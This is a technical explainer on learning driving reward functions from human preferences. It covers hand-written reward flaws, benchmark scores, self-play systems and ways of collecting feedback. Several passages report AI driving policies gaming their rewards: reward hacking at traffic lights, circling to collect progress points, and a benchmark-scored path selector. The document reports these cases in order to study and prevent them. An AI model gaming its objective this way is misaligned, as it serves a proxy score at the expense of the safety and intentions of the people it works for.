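# Learning reward functions from human preferences for autonomous vehicles

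## Background: rewards, policies and learning from comparisons

Learning a reward function from human preferences is a method of training self-driving cars and other robots when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. People watch pairs of short drives and say which is better. Engineers fit the reward function to these answers, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of driving people preferred, and then train the car's driving software to score highly. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. The score is an estimate from a limited number of human answers, and much of the research concerns how good that estimate is.

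### Reinforcement learning in one example

A car travelling at 12 metres per second on a two-lane road comes up behind a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second. The car can pass at once, leaving the cyclist little room, or stay behind until the oncoming lane is clear and then pass wide.

The *state* is the situation at one instant: the positions and speeds of the car, the cyclist and any oncoming traffic, and the shape of the road. Strictly, the current state and action must be enough to predict the next state as well as the full history would (Bıyık, 2022, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Stanford doctoral thesis). Real cars fall short of this because their cameras and other sensors pick up only part of the scene. An *action* is what the car does in one time step, such as steering slightly left while braking. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over a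 stretch of driving. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what the car observes into its next action or planned path.

A *reward function*, R, gives each step of driving a number that depends on the state before the step, the action, and the state after it. The sum of these numbers along a trajectory τ is the *return*, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write as

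G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s₍T−1₎, a₍T−1₎, s₍T₎).

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is one point per 10 metres of progress, minus 5 points for every second the car spends within 1.5 metres of the cyclist. Over ten seconds, a car that passes at once covers 120 metres and spends one second too close, so it scores 12 − 5 = 7 points. A car that follows at the cyclist's speed for six seconds and then passes wide covers 30 + 48 = 78 metres and scores slightly more, 7.8 points. If the penalty were 4 points, the close pass would score higher, by 8 to 7.8, and training would favour squeezing past cyclists.

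One trajectory is weak evidence about a policy, because the cyclist may wobble on one drive and a lorry may be oncoming on the next. Training therefore tries to raise the *expected return*, J(π) = E[G(τ)], which is the average return over the trajectories that policy π would produce from the whole range of starting situations. Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return over a sample of drives is an unbiased estimate of it. Knox and colleagues roughly describe many learning algorithms as alternating between estimating J for one or more policies from driving experience and using the estimate to choose new policies to try. Some formulations also apply a discount factor to later rewards, so a near miss now counts for more than one a minute later.

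### Why driving comes without a reward

An arcade game displays a score that can serve as the reward, but driving has no built-in score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the recent successes of large-scale reinforcement learning had come in domains like arcade games, where somebody had already specified the reward.

Knox and colleagues, most of them at Bosch, give four reasons why a reward function for driving is hard to specify. Good driving depends on many things, including progress, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and the effect on people outside the car. A designer has to measure each of these and combine them into a single number, which means deciding, for example, how much progress would justify frightening a cyclist. Passengers, cyclists, manufacturers and regulators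 would each weight the terms differently, and the weights may need to change from one region to another.

There is also no accepted way to check a proposed reward. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure the fit between a reward function and the interests of the people it affects. They report anecdotally that designers commonly train a policy, watch how it drives and judge the result subjectively. Lastly, much of the value of a trip arrives only at its end, so it is hard to tell how much any one moment of a long drive helped or hurt. This can lead designers to add rewards for intermediate behavior, such as keeping to the middle of the lane.

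Asking people for their preferences helps with the first difficulty, since raters can weigh the factors without naming them. It doesn't solve the checking problem, because a function fitted to people's answers needs testing against what people want just as much as a hand-written one does.

### Writing, copying or inferring

Engineers can write the reward by hand and tune it, which is called *reward engineering*. Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they reviewed. Engineers can also have the car copy human driving without using a reward, or they can infer a reward from what people do or say.

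Training a policy to copy expert drivers is called *imitation learning*. Each record in the training data pairs what a driver could see with what the driver did, and training adjusts the policy to minimize the average difference between its outputs and the recorded ones. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), highlights two weaknesses. The first is that errors compound. A car slightly off the lane centre is in a situation slightly unlike the recordings, so its next output is a little worse, and the deviation can grow until the car leaves the road. Expert recordings contain few examples of recovering from such a drift. The second is that the measure of difference can rate two planned paths as equally far from the expert's even when one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking.

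*Inverse reinforcement learning* also starts from demonstrations, but uses them to infer the reward the driver seems to have been pursuing. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) summarise the usual procedure in *APRIL*. A designer picks *features*, measured properties of the driving such as the car's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm computes the best policy for some initial weights, then changes the weights so that the expert's demonstration has a higher return than that policy. It repeats these two steps, always keeping the demonstration's return above that of every policy found so far. The resulting reward can rank drives in situations the expert never met.

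All this assumes that the demonstration is close to the best possible. Bıyık calls this assumption fundamental and says it rarely holds. In driving, even a person who drives well may not want to be driven that way. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in a simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course and returned later to experience four styles of automated driving on parts of it: an aggressive style, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own, which the researchers had disguised with new scenery and some smoothing.

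The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style from theirs on at least one task. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent favoured the style they *believed* was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent could not identify that style correctly. The sample was small and young, the simulator gave no sensation of motion, and the preference for a more defensive style was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. The size of the gap between how people drive and the style they prefer is therefore uncertain, but the gap is a problem for any method that infers what people want from how they drive.

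### Why comparing is easier

A *preference comparison* requires less of the rater, who sees two drives past the cyclist and says which is better. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) that people have difficulty demonstrating some behaviour, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and saying how much numerical reward a trajectory deserves. Someone who could not carry out a tight overtaking manoeuvre can still tell a good one from a bad one.

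Another problem with scores is that whether a rater gives the wide pass a 7 or an 8 depends on what they take a 10 to be, which may shift over an afternoon. The order of two drives does not depend on this. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, say that people cannot reliably assign a success value to a robot's action. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots, though they offer this as a reason for their design, not as the result of an experiment on raters.

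A comparison provides much less information than a demonstration. Ten seconds of demonstrated driving, sampled ten times a second, contain a hundred actions, while a choice between two ten-second clips provides at most one bit. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call preference learning very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous function of many dimensions from binary answers. They combine the two kinds of evidence, since even a poor demonstration can narrow down which comparisons are worth asking about.

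### The procedure in five steps

Applied to the cyclist, learning from comparisons runs as follows.

1. Generate clips. The current policy drives past many cyclists on many roads, usually in a simulator, and software cuts the trajectories into short clips and pairs them up.
2. Collect judgements. A rater watches each pair and picks the better clip. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and let raters call a pair equal or decline to compare it.
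3. Fit a reward. An algorithm adjusts a reward function until the clips that people preferred tend to have the higher totals. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the chance of preferring a clip to the difference between the two totals.
4. Train the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise its expected return under the fitted reward.
5. Test the result and repeat. Engineers examine how the car now drives, and clips from the new policy go back to the raters.

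The process is repeated because training changes what the car does. Suppose every clip in the first batch showed the car at least a metre from the cyclist. Those clips give no evidence of how raters would judge closer passes, so the fitted reward may score them highly by accident. Training will then push the policy towards them. Raters who see fresh clips of the new behaviour can mark it down. Christiano and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the video game Pong, where a program trained with a reward fitted only to early clips sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any.

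### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop* test the policy receives a recorded scene and plans a path, and a program scores the plan against the recording. No car follows the plan, so a mistake has no consequences. A standard score is the *average displacement error* (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the planned path and a reference path at matching moments:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖pₜ − qₜ‖,

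where pₜ is the planned position at moment t, qₜ is the reference position at the same moment, T is the number of moments, and the sum runs over all of them. Lower is better.

ADE does not measure how safely a plan passes the cyclist. If the recorded driver hung back, a policy that plans a safe, wide pass ends up tens of metres ahead of the recording and gets a bad score. If the recorded driver did pass, a plan that runs half a metre nearer to the cyclist throughout has an ADE of only 0.5 metres. That is much better than the 1.2 to 1.4 metres, over three seconds, that Yang and colleagues list for policies on an open-loop benchmark from Waymo, the robotaxi company.

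In a *closed-loop* test, the policy drives and has to respond to the consequences of its own actions. Testing this way on public roads is expensive and potentially dangerous, so researchers mostly use simulators. The Bench2Drive benchmark, for example, runs in the CARLA simulator with traffic that reacts to the car. Another widely used benchmark, NAVSIM, is harder to classify. In its first version, the policy plans once from recorded observations, and the software simulates the plan for a few seconds in a scene that does not react. Yang and colleagues count this as open-loop testing with simulation-based scores. The second version adds another stage, in which the new observations depend on what the policy did in the first.

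Open-loop scores are easy to compute and reproduce, but they cannot measure compounding errors, recovery or the reactions of other road users, so Yang and colleagues treat them as auxiliary evidence. Closed-loop results depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is. If a simulated cyclist never swerves, the simulation won't penalize a policy for passing too close. Some groups have tested on real vehicles, but their platforms, sensors and scenarios differ too much for easy comparison.

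### A short history

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag introduced preference-based policy learning in 2011 with robot swarms in mind. An expert could not write a reward for an individual robot, because the goal was defined only for the swarm as a whole. The expert could not demonstrate the behaviour either, but could watch and rank it. The robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against the best one so far, and the robot updated its model of the expert's preferences and selected another policy to show. APRIL, the 2012 successor, chose its demonstrations to reduce the number of rankings needed. Akrour and colleagues report that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, controlling an underpowered car on a hill and planning a cancer treatment.

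Two papers from 2017 set the directions for later work. Sadigh and colleagues applied learning from comparisons to simulated driving, using a method for generating informative questions, and then ran a study with real users. Bıyık and Sadigh describe the reward in this line of work as a weighted sum of features in which only the weights are unknown. This keeps the number of questions down, provided that the designer has chosen the right features. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used deep neural networks for both the reward and the policy, with no hand-picked features, and their raters compared hundreds to thousands of pairs per task. In one demonstration, they trained a car in the driving game Enduro to stay level with other moving cars.

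Since about 2023, teams have often started with a large model that has already learned to drive by imitation, then used preferences or rewards to adjust it. Many of these models build on a pretrained vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Yang and colleagues call this adjustment post-training. It often includes a penalty for straying from the imitation-learned policy, so that the car keeps the driving skills it started with. Methods that work from preferences usually skip the separate reward function and train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse paths. Other methods keep a numerical reward and take it from rule-based driving scores or learned judges. In several of the preference methods in the survey, a rule-based score or a vision-language model, rather than a human rater, determines which path counts as better.

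## What goes wrong with rewards written by hand

Before a team collects any judgements, it has to decide whether it needs them. A hand-written reward takes up no rater's time, and anyone on the team can read it. A typical example comes from the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, which Knox and colleagues give as

r = Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo.

Here Δd is the distance gained along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms, Δs and Δo, are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk and the opposite lane. The formula covers progress, collisions and lane-keeping, but not comfort. A later CARLA reward adds a penalty for sharp steering.

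The terms look sensible, but their weights do not. The car earns one point for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points if it is wrecked, which is as much as it earns for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The main deterrent to crashing is that a collision ends the drive, so the car earns nothing on the rest of the route.

### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for rewards like this one. They applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten of these in detail. Several checks need only the reward formula and some arithmetic, so an engineer can run them before training.

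A car that never leaves its parking space clearly does better than one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues could estimate the returns for both cases under nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. Six of the nine are shown here.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
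| A roundabout in CARLA (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving, end to end (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The first four rewards score the crash higher than the parked car. They give points for every metre or every moment of good driving, and the points from half a trip outweigh a single penalty. On the roundabout, a car moving at 5 metres per second gains 5 points every tenth of a second, while a collision loses it 10 points, which it gains in about a fifth of a second.

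The last two rewards pass. (For the crowd task, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.7, which leaves out the formula's term for speed at impact. The value −2,342 includes it and agrees with the rest of their calculation.)

### How much risk a reward accepts

Ranking a crash below a parked car is a low bar, since a reward can do that and still accept a great many crashes in exchange for progress. Knox and colleagues measure this with an *indifference point*, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

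G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and takes away 100 for a crash, and every trip is 10 km long. A successful trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95, and parking scores 0. Then

0 = 10p − 95(1 − p), so p = 95/105 ≈ 0.905.

The car breaks even at 9.5 successful trips for each crash. Those trips cover 95 km and the crashed one covers 5 km, so this is one crash per 100 km. If the car crashes less often than that, it scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

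The break-even distance in km equals the penalty in points, whatever the trip length. With trips of L km and a penalty of C points, the equation gives C/L − ½ successful trips per crash. Those trips cover C − L/2 km, and the half trip that ended in the crash adds L/2 km, for a total of C km.

The strictest of the nine rewards, for driving through crowds, breaks even at 1.02 km per crash, while the intersection reward breaks even at 0.11 km. Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates from police-reported crashes in the United States. None of the nine required safer driving than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old's, although one was for a racing game and should not be held to that standard. Under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still outscore a parked car.

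That ratio implies that the drunk teenager crashes about once in 2,000 km. Knox and colleagues put the added risk from alcohol at 37 times, so a sober teenager crashes about once in 75,000 km. Both distances are rough. For the reward in the example to require even a sober teenager's record, the penalty would have to be 75,000 points, or 7,500 times what a successful trip earns.

The two penalties lead to different decisions on an icy night when a trip has a one-in-20 chance of ending in a crash. With a penalty of 100, setting off has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 95 = 4.75, so the car should go. With a penalty of 75,000, the expected return is about −3,740, so the car should stay at home.

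Writing a crash penalty of 75,000 points into the formula causes trouble because a learner starts out driving badly. If it crashes on half its trips, it averages about −37,500 points a trip, while a parked car scores 0. If it improves to one crash in 100 trips, it still averages about −740. Driving scores higher than parking only once the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in 7,500. Long before then, the learning algorithm is likely to settle on keeping the car still, and a car that doesn't move gathers no experience from which to learn to drive better.

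Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think designers can avoid it by starting with a policy that already drives fairly well. Designers can also start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The low early penalty is a temporary training aid and doesn't change the definition of good driving.

An indifference point does not predict how often the trained car will crash. If a policy can avoid every crash without losing progress, it scores best by doing so, even with a penalty of 100. The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely means making less progress, as on the icy road.

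### Rewarding habits instead of results

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that nudge the learner towards good behaviour, on top of the rewards for the outcomes people care about. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used it, and two more arguably did. Some penalized changing lanes, drifting from the lane centre or steering away from straight ahead, and one rewarded overtaking.

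Staying in one lane and keeping to the middle are reasonable habits most of the time. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian beside its lane is behaving erratically. In a 2018 paper on a racing game, the researchers acknowledged that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Shaping can be made safe. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged if it equals the change in some score Φ of the car's situation. Without discounting, the bonus for a step is

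F = Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The intermediate values cancel when added up over a drive, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is zero wherever a drive ends, the total depends only on where the car started, which the policy can't influence. Eight of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail included shaping. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

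A badly chosen bonus can also open a loophole. In the best-known examples, a program travels in circles to collect a reward for progress and never reaches its goal. Knox and colleagues found no loopholes this obvious in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed such behaviour and changed the reward. To find subtler loopholes, they suggest taking a drive with the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two drives. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

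More recent work still runs into these problems. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a detailed map of a real city. At traffic lights, the policies earned reward in a way that defeated its purpose (reward hacking). They also had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

### Warnings in the design process

The stop signs are an example of a missing attribute, which is another of the eight things to check for. If a reward leaves out an outcome, that outcome doesn't count in training, so a reward for progress with no comfort term can produce violent acceleration. The opposite fault is counting an outcome twice. For example, a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both include damage to the car, which makes their combined weight harder to judge.

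Knox and colleagues treat these faults as warnings that call for a closer look. They also count it as a warning when designers tune a reward by trial and error until the trained policy drives acceptably. All eight author teams who described their design process to them had worked this way.

Tuning a reward this way is natural, but it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one set of roads and often a short training run. The final run may last longer and produce behaviour that the designer never saw. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm the designer used to tune it. Knox and colleagues do not object to tuning a separate shaping reward, or to changing the true reward when a drive reveals that the designer had misunderstood part of the task.

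The last check is whether a paper describes the problem completely. Only one of the ten papers gave the reward, the discount factor, the time step and the conditions that end a drive. These details can change what a reward means. In the crowd task, the car loses one point per second, so a parked car scores −120 under the 120-second limit. With a 60-second limit it would score −60, and the break-even distance would rise from 1.02 to about 3.2 km per crash, even though the reward formula stayed the same.

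Writing a reward that passes these checks is hard even for people who know them. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress as the fraction of the route completed. Under that definition, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most commuters would much prefer the second. They also considered expressing everything in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights. Some prices exist, such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation assigned to a statistical life in 2020. But designers would still have to put a price on fear, courtesy and discomfort, and Knox and colleagues did not propose a finished reward.

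### The case for writing the reward anyway

These flaws are at least as much a reason to write better rewards as to ask raters. Knox and colleagues could find most of the flaws because they could read the formulas. A neural network fitted to people's answers also trades progress against crashes at some rate, but nobody can read that rate off its weights. Knox and colleagues recommend applying the same checks to learned rewards.

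Some of the most important outcomes also have little to do with taste. A simulator can compute whether the car hit something, left the road or ran a red light, while a rater watching a short clip might miss it. Showing people thousands of clips is an inefficient way to learn a penalty for collisions. Preferences are more useful for questions such as how long to wait behind a cyclist.

Researchers have also moved from private formulas towards shared ones. The *PDM score* (PDMS, for Predictive Driver Model Score) comes from the NAVSIM benchmark, whose first version computes

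PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC measures whether the planned path avoids causing a collision, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, and TTC whether the car keeps a safe time to collision. EP measures progress, and C measures comfort. Each term runs from 0 to 1, and benchmarks usually report the result out of 100. If NC or DAC is zero, the whole score is zero, so a plan that drives into another car scores zero however far it gets.

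The gates score a crash below a parked car, which most of the earlier rewards failed to do. But if a team uses the PDM score directly as a reward, a very risky policy can still score higher than one that never moves. On a clear road, a car that stays still loses only the progress points and scores 7/12, or about 58 out of 100. A policy that drove perfectly on 60 per cent of its attempts and caused a crash on the other 40 per cent would average 60.

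Teams train driving policies on this score. One common method, group-relative policy optimization, has the policy propose several paths for the same scene and scores each one. It then makes the paths that scored above the group average more likely and the others less likely. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* that when the score is a single total, gains in progress can make up for losses in safety. If every path in the group is unsafe, ranking them against each other also doesn't reliably steer the policy towards safe driving.

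Their remedy is to penalize unsafe paths first. A safe path can earn positive credit only if no other safe path in the group beats it on progress, time to collision or comfort while at least matching it on the other two. They also set a minimum for progress, because otherwise the policy could improve its time to collision by slowing down. With these and other changes, their system recovered 440 of 658 scenes that it had initially failed, 73 more than with ordinary group-relative training. They still measured success by the PDM score, and the extra rules are themselves reward engineering.

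### A strong system trained on a written reward

The best evidence for hand-written rewards comes from large simulations. In *DriveZero*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the car and electronics company Xiaomi. They first trained a policy called DriveRL from scratch, giving it the exact positions of surrounding traffic. A second policy, DriveZero, then used DriveRL's paths to learn to drive from camera images. Neither policy copied human driving, though recorded drives supplied the scenes and goals.

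DriveRL's reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆) / 110).

The term h is the penalty for a serious failure. It is 1 point for a collision and a base of 2 points, adjusted for speed, for leaving the road. Such a failure ends the drive and sets d to 1, which removes the other rewards for that step. The term g is a single bonus of 0.5 for coming within 1.5 metres of the goal.

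The six q terms run from 0 to 1 and score lane crossing, position relative to the centreline, distance from the curb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because they are multiplied, a high score on one can't easily offset a low score on another. If five scores are perfect and the sixth is 0.2, the product is 0.2, whereas the average would be 0.87. A drive lasts up to 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so perfect driving throughout earns 1 point plus the goal bonus.

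In about 21 hours of training, the simulator ran roughly 52 billion of these steps, or about 330 years of driving. No group of people could have judged that much driving directly. A reward model could score it, but only by extrapolating from far fewer human answers.

DriveRL averaged 93.0 out of 100 over six tests on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from recorded drives. It beat a replay of the recorded human driver in all six. Its lead ranged from about 0.5 to 4 points in the three tests where traffic also followed the recording, which is the fairer comparison for a replay. With DriveZero, the camera-based system then outscored the human driver on NAVSIM, and extra simulated scenes helped its best version.

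| | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero, best version | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

The car got the higher score by covering more ground, although it did worse than the human on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the human hesitated on a clear road while the car drove on. The human may have been needlessly slow in some of these scenes and may have seen something missing from the benchmark's labels in others, but the benchmark scores both cases the same way.

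The NAVSIM result also warrants caution because DriveZero chooses its path using an estimate of the PDM score, the measure on which the benchmark grades it. It proposes 64 paths and picks one with a scorer that the Xiaomi team trained to predict the components of that score. In a smaller experiment, the same design scored 93.9 when it learned from human paths and 93.6 when it learned from DriveRL's. It reached 94.4 only after the team had DriveRL drive to alternative goals in the same scenes, producing paths that no recording could supply.

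The result on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that the team had not used for training, is harder to explain this way. DriveZero's best version scored 46.6 there, against 38.5 for the previous best, though it completed only 54.5 per cent of the routes on average. The team has also run DriveRL on a small fleet of real vehicles and demonstrated it in dense traffic, but *DriveZero* does not report collision or intervention rates for those drives.

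### Self-play and adjustable rewards

GIGAFLOW extends the simulation approach with self-play, in which copies of the policy drive among one another. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), GIGAFLOW's training lasted ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. *DriveZero* lists a GIGAFLOW result for only one nuPlan test, where it scored 93.8, well above most planners trained on human driving.

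GIGAFLOW also varies the coefficients of the reward during training instead of fixing them, so the policy is trained on many definitions of good driving and learns a range of behaviour. Sisask and colleagues used a similar method and confirmed that it produced the intended variety.

This means the designer no longer has to restart training because of a poor weight. But someone still has to choose the range of coefficients, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes the design effort as moving from shaping the reward to searching for that range.

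Scale alone does not make up for a narrow reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies by self-play on a simple and a more complex reward, for 100 billion steps each, then tested them in traffic made up of either copies of the policy or cars following a standard rule-based model. Collision rates differed between the two kinds of traffic. More training did not close this gap, which was wider under the more complex reward. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the related concern that policies trained only to maximize reward can drift from human habits and become hard for human drivers to anticipate.

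NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* framework makes this kind of training easier for other teams. According to its project page, it runs a driving policy in a simulator, scores the drives and trains the policy on the results. Users define the reward from the simulator's metrics, so the quality of the reward depends on them. The framework is still at an early stage, and its release is better evidence of demand for hand-written rewards than of how well they work.

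### Whether the 2021 criticisms still apply

DriveRL's reward avoids some of the mistakes of earlier rewards. Over a full 22-second drive without discounting, a perfect trip earns 1.5 points, a parked car with perfect soft scores earns 1, and a trip with a collision halfway earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the reward ranks all three correctly.

This reward does no better than the older ones on risk. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward at p = 0.75, or three successful drives for each crash. At 36 km/h, that is less than one kilometre per crash, and the distance would be even shorter if the parked car had less than perfect soft scores. The centreline term also counts as reward shaping by the standard of Knox and colleagues, because it rewards a habit of good driving.

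The trained policy drives much more safely than its break-even point, as expected when it can avoid most crashes with little loss of reward. On nuPlan's largest test set, with traffic replayed from recordings, DriveRL had a collision score of 98.75 out of 100 over 15-second scenarios. If each lost point means a collision in one of every 100 scenarios, that is one collision every 80 scenarios, or every 20 minutes of driving. Replayed traffic cannot react to the car, so this result doesn't predict the crash rate on real roads, and it doesn't show human-level safety.

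Red lights show most clearly that the older criticisms still matter. DriveRL receives the state of the traffic lights, but its reward has no term for obeying them. In a separate experiment, the Xiaomi team added one. In scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light, the violation rate fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. The benchmark does not count red-light violations, so a designer who tuned the reward to raise the benchmark score would remove the term that reduced them.

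The recent systems show that a hand-written reward can produce skilled driving, given enough simulation. They provide much less evidence that the reward's trade-offs are right, because most of their scores come from formulas with terms similar to those in the reward. A team that keeps its hand-written reward still has to compare the reward's rankings with people's. The team doesn't need a survey to rank a crash below staying parked, but it does need to ask people whether spending six seconds behind a cyclist is better than passing with a little over a metre to spare.

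## Collecting human judgements of driving and checking their quality

The simplest way to ask about the cyclist is to show people both drives and have them pick one. Other methods differ in how much effort they require from the rater and how much information they give the learning algorithm.

| Form of feedback | What it costs the rater | What it tells the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Watching two clips and pressing a key | Which clip is better, with no hint of how much better or why |
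| Choice with a reason | A further question about what mattered most | Which clip is better and which feature deserves more weight |
| Ranking | Watching several clips and keeping them all in mind | The order of every pair in the set |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Learning a scale and using it steadily | The order, plus the rough size of each gap |
| Takeover of the wheel | Constant attention during the drive, and the skill to step in | When the driving became unacceptable, and what a person did instead |
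| Spoken or physical correction | A remark, or a push on the controls | The direction of the change wanted, but only vaguely how far to go |
| Brain signals | Wearing electrodes and driving through test scenes | When something surprised the person or took effort |

Pairwise choices are quick, but training needs many of them. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had three people compare pairs of two-second clips by choosing left, right or "cannot tell". They made 2,000 comparisons in about ten hours, or 18 seconds each if 2,000 is the total for all three.

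Showing four clips as two separate pairs gives two comparisons, while ranking the same four gives six, because a ranking of n clips orders n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The six comparisons are not independent, since each clip appears in three of them, and one misplaced clip can make half of them wrong. Ratings also show how strongly a rater prefers one clip to another. Scores of 9, 8 and 2 distinguish a mild preference from a strong one, provided that the rater uses the scale consistently.

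Recording takeovers takes little extra effort when a safety driver is already in the car. But some drivers step in early out of caution, and an hour without a takeover only counts as approval if the driver was paying attention. A spoken correction such as "give her more room" identifies the feature and which way to change it, but the program still has to infer how much.

Asking people to explain their preferences may make their choices more reliable. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two simulated drives, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their choice. In a pilot with a few users, they estimated a constant β, which is zero for random answers and grows as people more reliably choose the drive with the higher reward. It averaged 1.6 when people only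 compared drives and 5.65 when they also gave a reason. Under the usual logistic model of choice, if two drives' rewards differ by 0.5, people would choose the one with the lower reward 31 per cent of the time at the first value and 6 per cent at the second.

Most of the users thought the extra question had helped them compare. However, when the algorithm was going to ask for a reason, it also tended to pick pairs of drives that differed in only a few features, so those pairs may just have been easier to compare.

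### Rewards from brain signals

Zhuang and colleagues collected their 2,000 comparisons as a baseline for feedback from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. About 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event, the recording tends to show a positive peak called the P3. Giving this feedback doesn't require the person to make a decision or stop driving.

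The team recruited 32 people but excluded 12 who got sick from the virtual-reality headset or did not engage enough with the task. The other 20 drove in the CARLA simulator behind a car that braked without warning. Their peaks were larger when they had to brake themselves than when software braked for them, and later peaks were associated with slower braking (p = 0.044).

A small neural network then learned to predict from images of the scene whether a braking event would produce a strong or a weak response. It was right 82 per cent of the time on data that the team had split roughly evenly between strong and weak responses. Once the network has been trained, electrodes are no longer needed. While the driving policy is being trained, the car loses p points at each step, where p is the predicted probability of a strong response. The rest of the reward is hand-written, with penalties of 100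 for a collision and 1 for idling, and a term for keeping a suitable gap.

| Average driving score, out of 100 | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With a reward from the 2,000 comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With the predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

Each figure comes from only five training runs, and the runs varied so much that the lead of brain recordings over comparisons could easily be chance. The two methods also had unequal data, since the brain recordings came from 20 people and the comparisons from three.

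The P3 marks surprise or effort, so it shouldn't be read as disapproval. A driver may be highly alert during a well-judged pass and relaxed during a rude one. The signal might help train a car to avoid certain situations, but it can't determine how long the car should wait behind a cyclist. Zhuang and colleagues also acknowledge that their predictor is specific to the scenario it was trained on.

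### What raters watch

A two-second clip is too short for the cyclist question. A rater who sees only two seconds of the car following at 5 metres per second doesn't know that it will soon pass wide, and may mark it down as slow. The full ten-second clip shows the trade-off, but the rater gives one answer for the whole clip, so the algorithm has to infer whether they disliked the wait, the pass or the return to the lane.

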